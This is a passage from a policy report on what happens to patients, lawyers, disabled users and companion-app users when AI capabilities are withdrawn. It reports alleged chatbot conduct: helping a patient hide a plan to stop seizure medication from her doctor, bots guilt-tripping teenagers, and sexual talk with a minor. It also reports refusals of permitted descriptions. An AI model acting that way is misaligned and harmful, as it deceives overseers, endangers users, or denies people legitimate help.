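An exemption for blindness apps would also leave out people with other disabilities who use AI. Of the 458 disabled people in the survey who used AI descriptions, 168 (37%) were sighted. At work, 25% of disabled participants used automatic captions, compared with 14% of participants without disabilities. One student who had trouble concentrating asked a chatbot to break assignments into small steps, and liked that it never became impatient.

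A developer could exempt individuals instead, but none of the signals it uses to sort customers, such as a payment card or an internet address, shows that someone is disabled. It would have to ask for medical proof, which many users would resent. The survey suggests that disabled people are at least as wary as others of giving private information to technology companies. People who use a friend's account or have no diagnosis on paper would still be left out.

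Narrowing what the developer removes for everyone is therefore more promising. If the model describes faces but never identifies the people, nobody has to prove that they qualify for an exemption, and it doesn't matter which app they use. For content filters, Hanuschock and Silverman go further and recommend that developers not censor descriptions or captions without the user's consent. One participant with a physical disability complained that the AI refused to describe photos because of adult content, and a deaf or hard-of-hearing participant wanted uncensored captions even in programmes that children might watch. A user-controlled setting would suit these cases, because an adult who wants to know what a film character said or what a picture shows is usually the only person affected. It wouldn't settle the dispute about faces, because the person in the photograph hasn't consented.

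## What happens to patients, clinicians and lawyers?

When a developer or a legislature stops a model from giving medical or legal advice, it usually assumes that people can ask a professional instead. Whether that is true depends on how they were using the model.

People who have no professional to ask may get no advice at all if the model stops answering them. A tenant facing eviction may not be able to afford a lawyer, and someone with depression may wait months for a therapist. Doctors and lawyers who use a general assistant such as ChatGPT can go back to doing the work themselves if they still have the skill, though it takes longer. Other people depend on a certified product, such as a medical device, that contains a general model. The product's maker may be unable to change models quickly, because the regulator approved the product with the old one. Nobody appears to have published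 a case in which a partial withdrawal disabled a certified product, so this risk is inferred from how regulators approve such products.

### OpenAI's rule on tailored advice

A new version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) took effect on 29 October 2025. It forbids customers to use OpenAI's services for "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. It also forbids them to automate high-stakes decisions in medicine, law, insurance and other sensitive areas without human review.

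Many people on social media concluded that ChatGPT would stop answering medical and legal questions. Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, denied this, writing that the clause was not new and that "model behavior remains unchanged", according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice*. The policy's list of changes describes the October update only as a move to one set of rules for all products. A comment in a forum thread named after the rumour, *ChatGPT’s usage terms now forbid it from giving legal and medical advice*, quoted a report in The Verge that OpenAI had previously kept three separate policies. The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* also found no recent change to the rules on sensitive topics.

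OpenAI's rule applies to what customers do with the answers. Anthropic had a filter to enforce its limits on biology in Fable 5, but OpenAI announced no filter for advice. The law firm Baker Donelson told its clients in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that people could still ask OpenAI's tools for legal, medical and financial advice, and that the revisions were essentially an attempt to limit liability. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* also described the clause as a way of shifting responsibility to users. Ten weeks after the revisions, on 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records to the chatbot, and Anthropic followed four days later with Claude for Healthcare, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital*.

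A person who asked ChatGPT about a rash lost nothing in October 2025. Organizations that build tools on OpenAI's model have more reason to worry. The clinic's intake tool would comply, because a doctor reads every summary. But a housing charity with no lawyer on its staff might use the model to tell tenants how to answer an eviction notice. The charity would probably have to find a lawyer or drop the service, although the tenants could get much the same advice by asking ChatGPT directly.

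### The death of Bowen Wan

Bowen Wan was a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle with epilepsy. The drug lamotrigine controlled her seizures but sometimes made it hard for her to find words. After Amazon laid her off, she worried that this side effect would hurt her job interviews and her application for permanent residence. In January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about lowering her dose, and she died in February.

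Wan's parents sued OpenAI in late October. *A Woman Asked ChatGPT How to Get Off Her Seizure Meds* (Cara, 2026) summarises their complaint. They concede that ChatGPT sometimes advised her to talk to her doctor, but allege that it also wrote a 25-day plan for stopping the drug completely and encouraged her to continue despite her concerns. Before an appointment with her doctor, it allegedly told her not to mention the plan. When she declined a blood test that would have shown the falling level of the drug, it allegedly praised her "very robust avoidance strategy". By 10 February she had stopped taking the drug and was reporting possible seizures, which ChatGPT allegedly attributed to withdrawal. She died about two days later, and the official cause was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

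These remain allegations, although New York Times reporters have seen all of Wan's conversations with ChatGPT. People with epilepsy who take their medicine can also die suddenly, so the two sides will probably dispute the cause. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it involved an early version of ChatGPT that was no longer available. The company retired GPT-4o, the model Wan mostly used, on 13 February, the day before she was found.

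If the complaint is accurate, OpenAI's written rule did not protect Wan, although it had been in force for three months when ChatGPT wrote the plan. Wan also had a doctor, so the chatbot was not her only source of advice. Her parents mainly allege that ChatGPT helped her avoid the people who could have stopped her.

A filter that blocked every question about seizure drugs might have prevented this, but it would also block someone asking at two in the morning what to do about a missed dose. The complaint supports a narrower restriction, under which a model would refuse to write schedules for stopping a drug when stopping it can kill, and refuse to help anyone hide such a plan from a doctor. The model couldn't verify a doctor's approval, so it would also refuse some patients who had it, though they could at least call their doctor.

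Court cases can't settle how far a developer should go in withdrawing capabilities, because they mostly record harm from what chatbots told people. People have filed dozens of these lawsuits, but someone who gets no answer and then delays going to hospital is much less likely to sue, or even to know that a better answer was possible.

### State laws on therapy and professional advice

Illinois had already gone further than OpenAI in August 2025, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which forbids anyone to use AI for therapeutic decisions. The act also bars AI tools from interacting directly with patients or writing treatment plans, according to Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots*. Licensed professionals may still use AI for administrative and supplementary work, according to *Gov Pritzker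 Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), a release from IDFPR, the state agency that enforces the act. Baker Donelson's *Illinois Passes Extensive Law Regulating AI in Behavioral Health* reports that the act took effect immediately, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Peer support and religious counselling are exempt, according to *An Illinois AI therapy ban* (2025), a post that quotes the statute.

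After Illinois banned AI therapy, the therapy app Ash, which had advertised itself as the first AI designed for therapy, stopped people in the state from setting up a profile, according to the Washington Examiner's *Illinois becomes first state to ban AI therapy*. The restriction applied to a group defined by location. Nobody appears to have counted how many people it affected or followed what they did next.

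Bob Morgan, who sponsored the law in the state legislature, argued that "unqualified chatbots with no malpractice liability" must not replace mental health care. Patients harmed by a human therapist can complain to a licensing board or sue for malpractice, and Ash's users could do neither in the same way. But the law does not add any therapists, and Popular Science noted that the country has too few. The magazine also expected people to keep asking general chatbots for help. Someone Ash turned away could describe the same problem to ChatGPT. Judging the law's effect on patients requires knowing whether Ash was any better at therapy than ChatGPT.

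Other states have followed. In November 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) listed Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. Two weeks earlier, *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a page on an app maker's site, listed six states, including Utah but not Colorado or Maine. Part of the difference comes from method. Moen included only laws available from an official source and counted any law aimed at mental-health chatbots, including Utah's, which regulates them without banning them.

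Some legislators want to restrict chatbot advice in every licensed profession. By March 2026 the New York Senate had advanced a bill, S7263, that would bar chatbots from giving "substantive" advice that only a licensed lawyer, doctor or other professional could legally give. People could sue the chatbot's "proprietor", meaning whoever owns, operates or deploys it, but a developer that only licenses the underlying technology to someone else would be exempt (Yolin 2026, *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*).

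The bill would therefore put the legal risk on integrators, who are often much smaller than the developer. If the six-person firm offered its medicine checker directly to patients in New York, it could face lawsuits over answers from a model it can't inspect. It might well remove the feature itself, even if the developer had no objection. Bloomberg Law's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objected that the bill reaches far beyond its stated target, chatbots that impersonate professionals, and that courts would have to guess where information ends and professional practice begins. That uncertainty would lead cautious firms to cut more than the law requires. New York's was one of nearly 100 chatbot bills that state legislators introduced in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

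### Do doctors keep the skill they would fall back on?

A doctor who loses an AI tool can work without it only if using the tool hasn't weakened the skill it replaced. The best evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. The AI in these studies is a narrow image detector that marks suspected growths on the screen, not a language model, and no developer withdrew it. The studies are still relevant to withdrawal because researchers measured how doctors performed without a tool they had become used to.

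*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced an AI detector in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined at random whether the detector was on, so the same doctors used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the change, leaving out the first 100 at each centre. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

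The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, so the rate might have been expected to rise. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower.

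However, the centres also became much busier. After Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, they could take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that doctors might have found growths less often because they were tired or hurried. He also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

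The study's results from days when the detector was on strengthen the objection about workload. The detection rate on those days was 25.3%, also lower than before the centres had AI, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A heavier workload would lower detection whether or not the detector was on. Loss of skill could do so too, but only if the detector made up for only part of the loss. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

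van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, disputed the word "deskilling". They argued that doctors shift their attention to other tasks when a tool reliably takes over one of them, and that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let the unaided skill lapse. They recommended regular practice with the AI switched off. In a reply, Budzyń and two colleagues described their own study as generating a hypothesis, not proving one.

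A Norwegian trial has since tested something closer to a real withdrawal. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics, first without a detector, then with one, and then after its removal. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

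| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors | Norway, inexperienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, after exposure to it | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| When the last figure was measured | On AI-free days, while AI was in use on others | After the detector was removed | After the detector was removed |

The trial found no lasting loss of skill in either group. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients and other factors. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once the AI is permanently removed.

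The trial can't rule out a substantial loss, however. For experienced doctors, its confidence interval is compatible with a final rate from about 23% to about 31%, and the lower end would be a drop of five points, almost as large as the Polish one. The detector also didn't improve these doctors' results while it was on, so they may never have depended on it. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed only a few examinations in the last phase (14 in one case).

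Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without AI held steady after AI was introduced. The study ran for three years, so the experience doctors gained in that time could have hidden a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A lasting loss of skill among doctors is a reasonable worry, but the evidence for it so far is weak.

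The more immediate danger may be that a doctor doesn't know the tool has stopped working. Endoscopists can see whether the detector is marking the screen, but the doctor at the clinic gets no sign that the intake tool's warnings are missing. In an earlier mammography experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, doctors detected less when they expected AI support. If the same holds for medicine checks, an unnoticed failure would do more harm than an obvious one, because the doctor would check less carefully while relying on warnings that never came.

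There appears to be no comparable study of doctors who used a language model and then lost some of its capabilities. Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire, commenting on the Polish results, warned of the risk if support "becomes suddenly unavailable", but she was referring to cyber-attacks and IT failures. Nobody has published a count of patients harmed by a partial withdrawal.

### Blood oxygen on the Apple Watch

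People can also lose a health feature for reasons unrelated to health. Apple's watches used to measure the wearer's blood oxygen. Masimo, a medical technology company, won a patent case against Apple in 2023 at the US International Trade Commission, which banned imports of the infringing watches. Apple kept the sensor in the watch but got round the ban with software that disabled the feature in the United States, according to AppleInsider's *US ITC won't allow Masimo to bring back the Apple Watch ban*.

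Apple removed the feature at the end of 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Watch Blood Oxygen Tracker Back in US With Workaround* (2025), and restored it on 14 August 2025. In the new version, the watch collects the readings, but the owner's iPhone calculates and displays the result (Apple, 2025). A US Customs ruling made this possible. The trade commission then examined whether the redesign infringed Masimo's patents. It ended the case in April 2026, after a judge found no infringement, according to the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal.

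The patent dispute left some buyers without a health feature that no doctor or regulator had called unsafe. Watches that already had the feature kept it, as did those bought abroad, so an American owner lost it only by replacing an old watch with one that had it disabled. A model developer has to protect existing users deliberately, because old and new customers send their requests to the same model. Anthropic did so in September 2026, when it let existing accounts keep an editing ability that it denied to new ones.

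There seems to be no study of whether watch buyers missed a warning sign in the meantime. Anyone who needed a reading could buy a cheap fingertip device, though it wouldn't take readings in the background as a watch does. Patients who lose a chatbot's explanation of their test results may not have such a simple replacement.

### Lawyers and the loss of a model

Lawyers saw an example of sudden withdrawal in June 2026, when Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 for everyone. In a note that month, the law firm Steptoe said the main problem was continuity, because a team that had standardised on one model could lose it without warning and with no return date. It advised firms not to let critical work depend on a single tool, and to consider continuity when choosing a supplier. It added that, under a nationality rule like the one in the June order, global firms might have to decide by citizenship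 which lawyers could use which tools.

Lawyers' professional rules give little direct guidance on losing an AI capability. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, require lawyers to be competent and diligent. The official comments add that competent lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology, and that a lawyer who practises alone may need a plan for someone else to take over clients' cases if the lawyer dies or becomes disabled. Although the drafters weren't thinking of language models, a lawyer who can't finish a brief on time without one particular model has a similar gap in planning. A court need not extend the deadline because a supplier withdrew the model.

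Lawyers have to keep clients' information confidential, so before they paste a client's documents into a substitute assistant, they need to check what its provider stores and who can see it. A large firm can check two or three suppliers in advance, but a lawyer working alone may not check any until the original model is withdrawn.

Steptoe reported no missed deadline or harmed client. There is even less evidence about people who represent themselves in court. They have the same deadlines as lawyers, and if a model stops explaining the forms, they may have no one else to ask.

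## What happens to people attached to a companion chatbot?

A lawyer who loses a model can at least say what a replacement has to do. Many users of companion chatbots can't, because what they valued was a particular personality. A companion chatbot plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character, often for months or years. Its developer can change that personality overnight while the app, the account and the old messages stay in place. (Therapy apps such as Ash also offer comfort, but they present themselves as treatment.)

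### Replika in February 2023

Replika is an American companion app made by Luka. In early 2023, its paying subscribers could engage in erotic role-play with their companions, and roughly half of all users had a romantic relationship with theirs. On 3 February, Italy's data-protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The authority gave the company 20 days to meet its requirements or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue.

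Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for everyone, including adults outside Italy, without warning. Companions that used to flirt back now replied with lines such as "let's change the subject". The rest of the app kept working, so this was a partial withdrawal. Users didn't know why the change had happened or how long it would last, and moderators of the app's Reddit forums posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines.

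On 24 March, seven weeks later, Luka let users switch back to their original companions, including erotic role-play, but only if they had signed up before 1 February. The chief executive said the company had to give users "their partners back exactly the way they were".

The most detailed study of the episode is *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 people in Reddit's Replika forums from January and February 2023 and used software to sort them by sentiment. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before 3 February to 141 a day afterwards, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. To check for seasonal patterns, the researchers made the same comparison for 2022. The daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points in 2023 and fell by one point in 2022.

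To measure distress, the researchers counted posts containing phrases such as "I want to die" or "I feel alone". The count rose from 4 before the changes to Replika to 63 after them, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of posts. The rate increased fivefold, but the numbers are small. At the old rate, about 13 of the later posts would have contained such phrases, so there were about 50 more than expected. The researchers also read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious problems such as depression. Only 34 explicitly described a mental health struggle, though 32 of those blamed the changes. Posts containing the word "refund" increased much more, from 3 to 321.

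### Why a changed companion can feel like a lost one

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the reaction to "identity discontinuity", the sense that the companion is no longer the same individual. Earlier research found that people judge whether someone is still the same person more by moral character and personality than by memory. A companion who remembers everything but suddenly rejects all affection may therefore seem like a different person.

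The researchers tested this idea in two experiments, with 320 and 302 users of companion apps. Each participant imagined an update to their own companion and rated how much they would mourn.

| Imagined update | Average mourning score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| First experiment: no change | 8 |
| No change, with the option to return to the old version | 16 |
| The companion turns cold | 51 |
| The companion turns cold, with the option to return | 39 |
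| Second experiment: no change | 14 |
| The companion understands language better | 21 |
| The companion can love hundreds of other users at once | 40 |

The option to return reduced mourning but didn't remove it. When nothing had changed, the same option made people slightly more uneasy, and the researchers suggest it made them suspect a hidden change. The second experiment shows that an upgrade can also upset people if it alters the relationship.

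Because the researchers assigned the scenarios at random, the differences in the ratings come from the scenarios. But participants only imagined the updates, and psychologists have often found that people overestimate how long a bad event will upset them. Participants also rated identity and mourning on the same page, which makes it hard to show that their judgments about identity caused the mourning. The explanation still fits what happened at Replika, where some users of the free version, who never had erotic role-play, complained that their companions' personalities had changed.

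### GPT-4o and the Keep4o movement

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed an older model, GPT-4o, for most users. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. Users protested on the social network X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option. OpenAI removed it again on 13 February 2026, this time after giving users notice on 29 January.

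Removing a model from ChatGPT is closer to a retirement than to a partial withdrawal, so most of the evidence from this case is indirect. But OpenAI also made a capability cut between the two removals. In late September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that it could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. People who relied on GPT-4o for comfort could still select it, but might lose it in the conversations where they wanted it most. OpenAI had a safety reason to prefer newer models, because it had reported that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o.

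Two studies in 2026 examined what the protesters wrote. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English posts that 381 accounts published between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers coded every post using ten categories. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model, 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. Most posts (59%) fitted none of the categories.

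Users who relied on the model for work lost both the tool and the habits they had built around it, such as knowing its quirks, which prompts suited it and how to fit its answers into their routines. One person who had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". Integrators face the same problem when a model changes, but people using a chat app have no test suite and usually no second supplier.

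Other users had given the model a name. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui", and another regretted not having had a chance to say goodbye. Lai compares them with users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed altogether. An earlier study by Jaime Banks found that some Soulmate users tried to recreate their companion on another service, but few Keep4o posters described doing that. Many saw the companion as inseparable from OpenAI's model, so only getting the model back could restore it.

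Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, studied a much larger sample: 61,846 posts in 38 languages, which 6,270 accounts published between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, sorted them according to Wu's written rules. Of the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. Each could count towards two categories:

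| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support and a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The model's style and the quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public values, including accessibility | 25% |
| Personalised help and a shared working history | 11% |

These figures don't show how many people lost an accessibility aid, because Wu grouped accessibility with equality, human-AI relationships and other public concerns. A disabled user who wrote that no other model described pictures as well might also have been counted under "no equivalent replacement".

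The figure for working habits is uncertain too. Wu has checked the coding of reasons on only 200 posts, comparing one human researcher with the majority verdict of five models. Their agreement was lowest, of the six categories, for personalised help and shared history, with a kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The checks on the other parts of the coding were unfinished.

Wu also sorted the protesters' demands, which appeared in 27,560 posts. In 5,746 of these (21%), they wanted OpenAI to stop or reverse changes to how the model behaved, such as switching models mid-conversation or adding safety restrictions. This is probably the nearest thing to a count of complaints about partial withdrawal. They asked for compensation or another specific remedy in only 311 posts.

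### Character.AI's exclusion of minors

Character.AI lets people chat with characters created by other users. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, according to Fortune (2025). Until then, it would limit minors to two hours of chat a day and gradually lower that limit. It also introduced new age checks. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the decision affected about 10% of the app's 20 million users.

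The company said it was responding partly to questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Minors could still make images and reread their old chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*, and the company planned other activities for them, such as making videos and stories with the characters.

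Some teenagers grieved when Character.AI banned users under 18. One wrote on Reddit, "I cried over it for days", according to WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships*. Olga Lopez, who was 13, described losing the memories she shared with the bots, although the transcripts remained. Another teenager had used the app for comfort when friends or a therapist weren't available. Child-safety advocates praised the ban, and the chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said it "wasn't a very hard decision".

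Nobody appears to have followed these teenagers to find out what they did next. Some probably stayed on the platform. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, found the age limits easy to evade with a false birth date and reported anecdotal signs that young people were still getting in. A 15-year-old who does this gets the adult service, without the protections meant for minors. Others lost uses of the chatbots that had little to do with attachment. In The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026), researchers who had studied young users pointed out that the ban also ended creative and playful experiments.

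Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. It announced a buyer for the platform in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), and the platform is to keep running under its new owner.

### Does distress mean harm?

The posts show that some people suffered when a companion changed or disappeared. It is harder to establish how many suffered, for how long, and whether they would have been better off if nothing had changed.

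Upset people are more likely to post, so forum posts can overstate how common distress is. Suppose a change badly upsets 5% of an app's users, half of them write about it, and 1% of the other users post anything at all. Among 1,000 users, that makes 25 upset posters and about 10 others, so more than 70% of posters are upset, compared with 5% of users. The 3,784 people in the Replika study were about 0.15% of the app's 2.5 million active users, and the accounts in Wu's sample published an average of ten posts each. Comparing posts before and after a change doesn't remove the problem, because the change itself brings upset people to the forum. Daily posts in the Replika forums quadrupled after 3 February. Forum posts may also underrepresent severe crises, since someone in one may not post at all.

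Grief can also pass, but neither the Replika data nor Wu's data show whether it did. The Replika data end in February, more than three weeks before Luka restored the old companions, so they also can't show whether the restoration helped. In Wu's data, the number of posts declined gradually after GPT-4o's final removal, which could mean that users had recovered, moved to another service or given up hope.

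De Freitas and colleagues also asked 120 Replika users how much they would mourn various losses. On a 100-point scale, users rated losing their companion at 64 on average and losing a pet at 75. Most people who lose a pet recover without treatment, though a few don't. A companion chatbot may matter more to people who have nobody else to talk to, and such people may be common among its heaviest users.

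Continued use can do damage too, particularly to teenagers. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about several chatbots, including Character.AI, Replika and ChatGPT. A classifier had identified the posts as likely to come from people aged 13 to 17. Users described giving up sleep, schoolwork and friends. Some bots acted upset when the user planned to be away, and one user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. Another told a bot that they were underage, but it kept using sexual language.

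The researchers had searched for posts about attachment and distress, so the collection doesn't show how common these problems are. But it is evidence that teenagers, like adults, see these problems. Drexel University (2026) reported that teenagers in an earlier study worried that their own attachments were becoming unhealthy.

Even strong opposition to a model's withdrawal is weak evidence of whether the withdrawal helped or harmed people, unless someone also measures how they sleep, work and feel before and after it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead its users to oppose its removal. On that view, a campaign to save a model could be a symptom of the problem that justified removing it. This may be true of some users, but it doesn't apply to someone who lost a business routine, and a company could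 use the argument to dismiss any complaint.

### Gradual change or an immediate stop

The case for a gradual change is strongest for people who use a companion to cope. In Namvarpour and colleagues' collection, one user described a panic attack after waking to find the site unavailable. A few weeks' notice gives them time to tell a parent, find other support, save their conversations and say goodbye. Some teenagers in the study accepted limits on sexual content but objected to losing everything at once, and users asked for time to adjust.

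A company may have good reason to stop at once, because a delay could prolong the danger. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a breakdown closely tied to his sexual and romantic relationship with a Character.AI bot. In 2026, Character.AI settled several lawsuits that accused it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide. A settlement doesn't prove that the chatbot caused a death, but a company that takes the possibility seriously has good reason not to allow four more weeks. A teenager who recovers from a month of grief is better off than one who comes to serious harm during the transition. A countdown could also make things worse if a child becomes more absorbed in a companion that acts hurt about the goodbye.

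Character.AI's schedule was a compromise, but it was harder on heavy users. Some teenagers reportedly used the app for up to seven hours a day, so the initial two-hour limit cut their daily use by as much as five hours. Someone who chatted for 20 minutes a day might not have noticed a change for weeks. The limit also capped each person's total use over the 27 days at about 54 hours, and at less once the company lowered it.

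How much those hours matter depends on the source of the danger. If it is particular content, such as sexual role-play with a minor, the company can remove that content the same day and leave ordinary conversation running for a while. None of the evidence suggests that teenagers need time to adjust to losing sexual content. If the danger is attachment that builds up over months, a few more weeks add little to it, and an abrupt ending may do more harm. But if a single conversation could push a suicidal teenager to act, even one more day of access is hard to defend for that person. Character.AI's stated reason, that open-ended chat might be harmful in itself, could refer to either attachment or a dangerous conversation.

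The Italian order concerned Italy and the exposure of minors, so the protective argument does not explain how Luka treated adults. Luka had 20 days to meet the requirements and could have used that time to warn adults in other countries.

The only remedy that reduced mourning in the experiments was the option to return to the old companion. Minors also can't have that option, because restoring the companion would bring back the risk, so what the company offers them instead matters more. Videos and stories with the same characters might occupy a bored teenager, but they do little for one who used the app because there was nobody to talk to at night.

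## What notice and recourse does the law give?

Luka gave Replika's users no warning before it changed their companions in 2023. Regulators had already faced a similar problem in app stores, where a small company can lose its product because a much larger one changes a rule.

### Removals from app stores

In 2018 Apple added Screen Time to the iPhone, which let people limit their own and their children's use of the phone. Apple then began removing rival apps from its App Store, the only place where developers could offer software to iPhone owners. Fortune (2019) cited a New York Times count that Apple had removed 11 of 17 parental-control apps. One developer said, "Suddenly we don't have a business anymore."

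Apple objected to mobile device management (MDM), a technology that companies use to control their employees' phones. It argued in *The facts about parental control apps* (2019) that MDM exposed a child's location, email accounts and browsing history to outsiders. Apple said it had given developers 30 days to submit a corrected app, but one developer told the Times that there had been no warning.

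Thirty days was little use to a developer who didn't know what would satisfy Apple. A US House Judiciary subcommittee investigating Apple's market power described a developer who had spent more than $200,000 on a parental-control app and another $30,000 fixing the problem Apple identified. Apple then told the developer that it would no longer support such apps in the store. The company had approved hundreds of updates to these apps over the years, and other apps that used MDM stayed on sale. Some developers won a reprieve after going public. The maker of an app called Mute announced the app's shutdown in a blog post on 22 October 2018 and published another post, "Apple Called", five days later.

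In early June 2019, Apple again allowed parental-control apps to use MDM if they didn't share the data with third parties (*Apple Reverses Course on MDM and Parental Control Apps*, 2019). The subcommittee noted that Apple reinstated many of the apps on the day the press reported that the Justice Department was investigating the company. OurPact, removed in February, returned in July, according to NDTV. Apple's worry about MDM was reasonable, but it could have set this condition at the start. Meanwhile, parents wrote to Apple that Screen Time was more complicated and less restrictive than the app they had lost.

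Google's changes came closer to a capability cut, because apps could stay in its Play store if they gave up a function. In late 2017 Google emailed developers whose apps used Android's accessibility services, which let software operate the phone on a disabled person's behalf. According to Android Central's *Apps using Accessibility Services improperly could be removed from the Play Store*, developers had 30 days to explain to users how their use of the services helped disabled people, or stop using them. Some popular apps used the services for other purposes, such as Tasker, which automated chores on the phone. Android Police's *Google pauses accessibility app ban* (2017) reported that in December Google paused the deadline and let developers make a case for their apps.

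In October 2018 Google restricted apps' access to text messages and call logs, this time with a fuller procedure. According to Bankhead (2019), *Reminder SMS/Call Log Policy Changes*, Google emailed the affected developers and gave them 90 days to drop the permissions or file a form justifying them. Filing the form extended the deadline to 9 March 2019, about five months after the announcement. Google listed the criteria it applied, approved more uses in response to feedback, and pointed developers to narrower tools for common tasks such as verifying an account by text.

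Tens of thousands of developers had complied or filed the form by January. Cerberus, an app for finding lost and stolen phones, still had to remove several functions, including one that let users control a missing phone by text message when it had no internet connection. Google refused the developer's request for an exemption, and a later version of the form explicitly ruled out this use. Google also refused Tasker at first, but then granted it an exemption. According to Android Police's *Google's new SMS and call permission policy is crippling apps* (2019), smaller apps that seemed to fit Google's own exceptions were less successful, and their appeals appeared to be handled by software. Five months' notice helped developers who could do without the permission, but Cerberus needed someone to reconsider the decision.

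Google's current help pages describe a similar process. Google emails the developer about any action it takes, with instructions for appealing. It allows one appeal for each removal or other enforcement action, and answers appeals only in Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean, although it may send the removal notice in another language.

### The EU's rules for platforms

The EU made part of this procedure compulsory while the Apple dispute was still under way. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150*, which was adopted on 20 June 2019 and has applied since July 2020, protects businesses that reach consumers through "online intermediation services", such as marketplaces and app stores.

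A platform that ends its whole service to a business must give 30 days' notice and a statement of reasons that refers to the specific facts. If the platform only restricts or suspends individual products, it must give the statement by the time the restriction takes effect, but there is no minimum notice period. In both cases the business can explain its side through the platform's complaints process, and a platform that reverses its decision must reinstate the business without undue delay.

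The regulation sets a separate notice period for changes to a platform's terms, which it defines broadly enough to include specifications. A platform must give at least 15 days' notice, and more if businesses need time to adapt their products. The preamble cites the removal of "entire features" as a change likely to require such adaptation. A change made without the required notice is void. This is the closest thing to a rule on capability cuts in the EU and US law discussed here.

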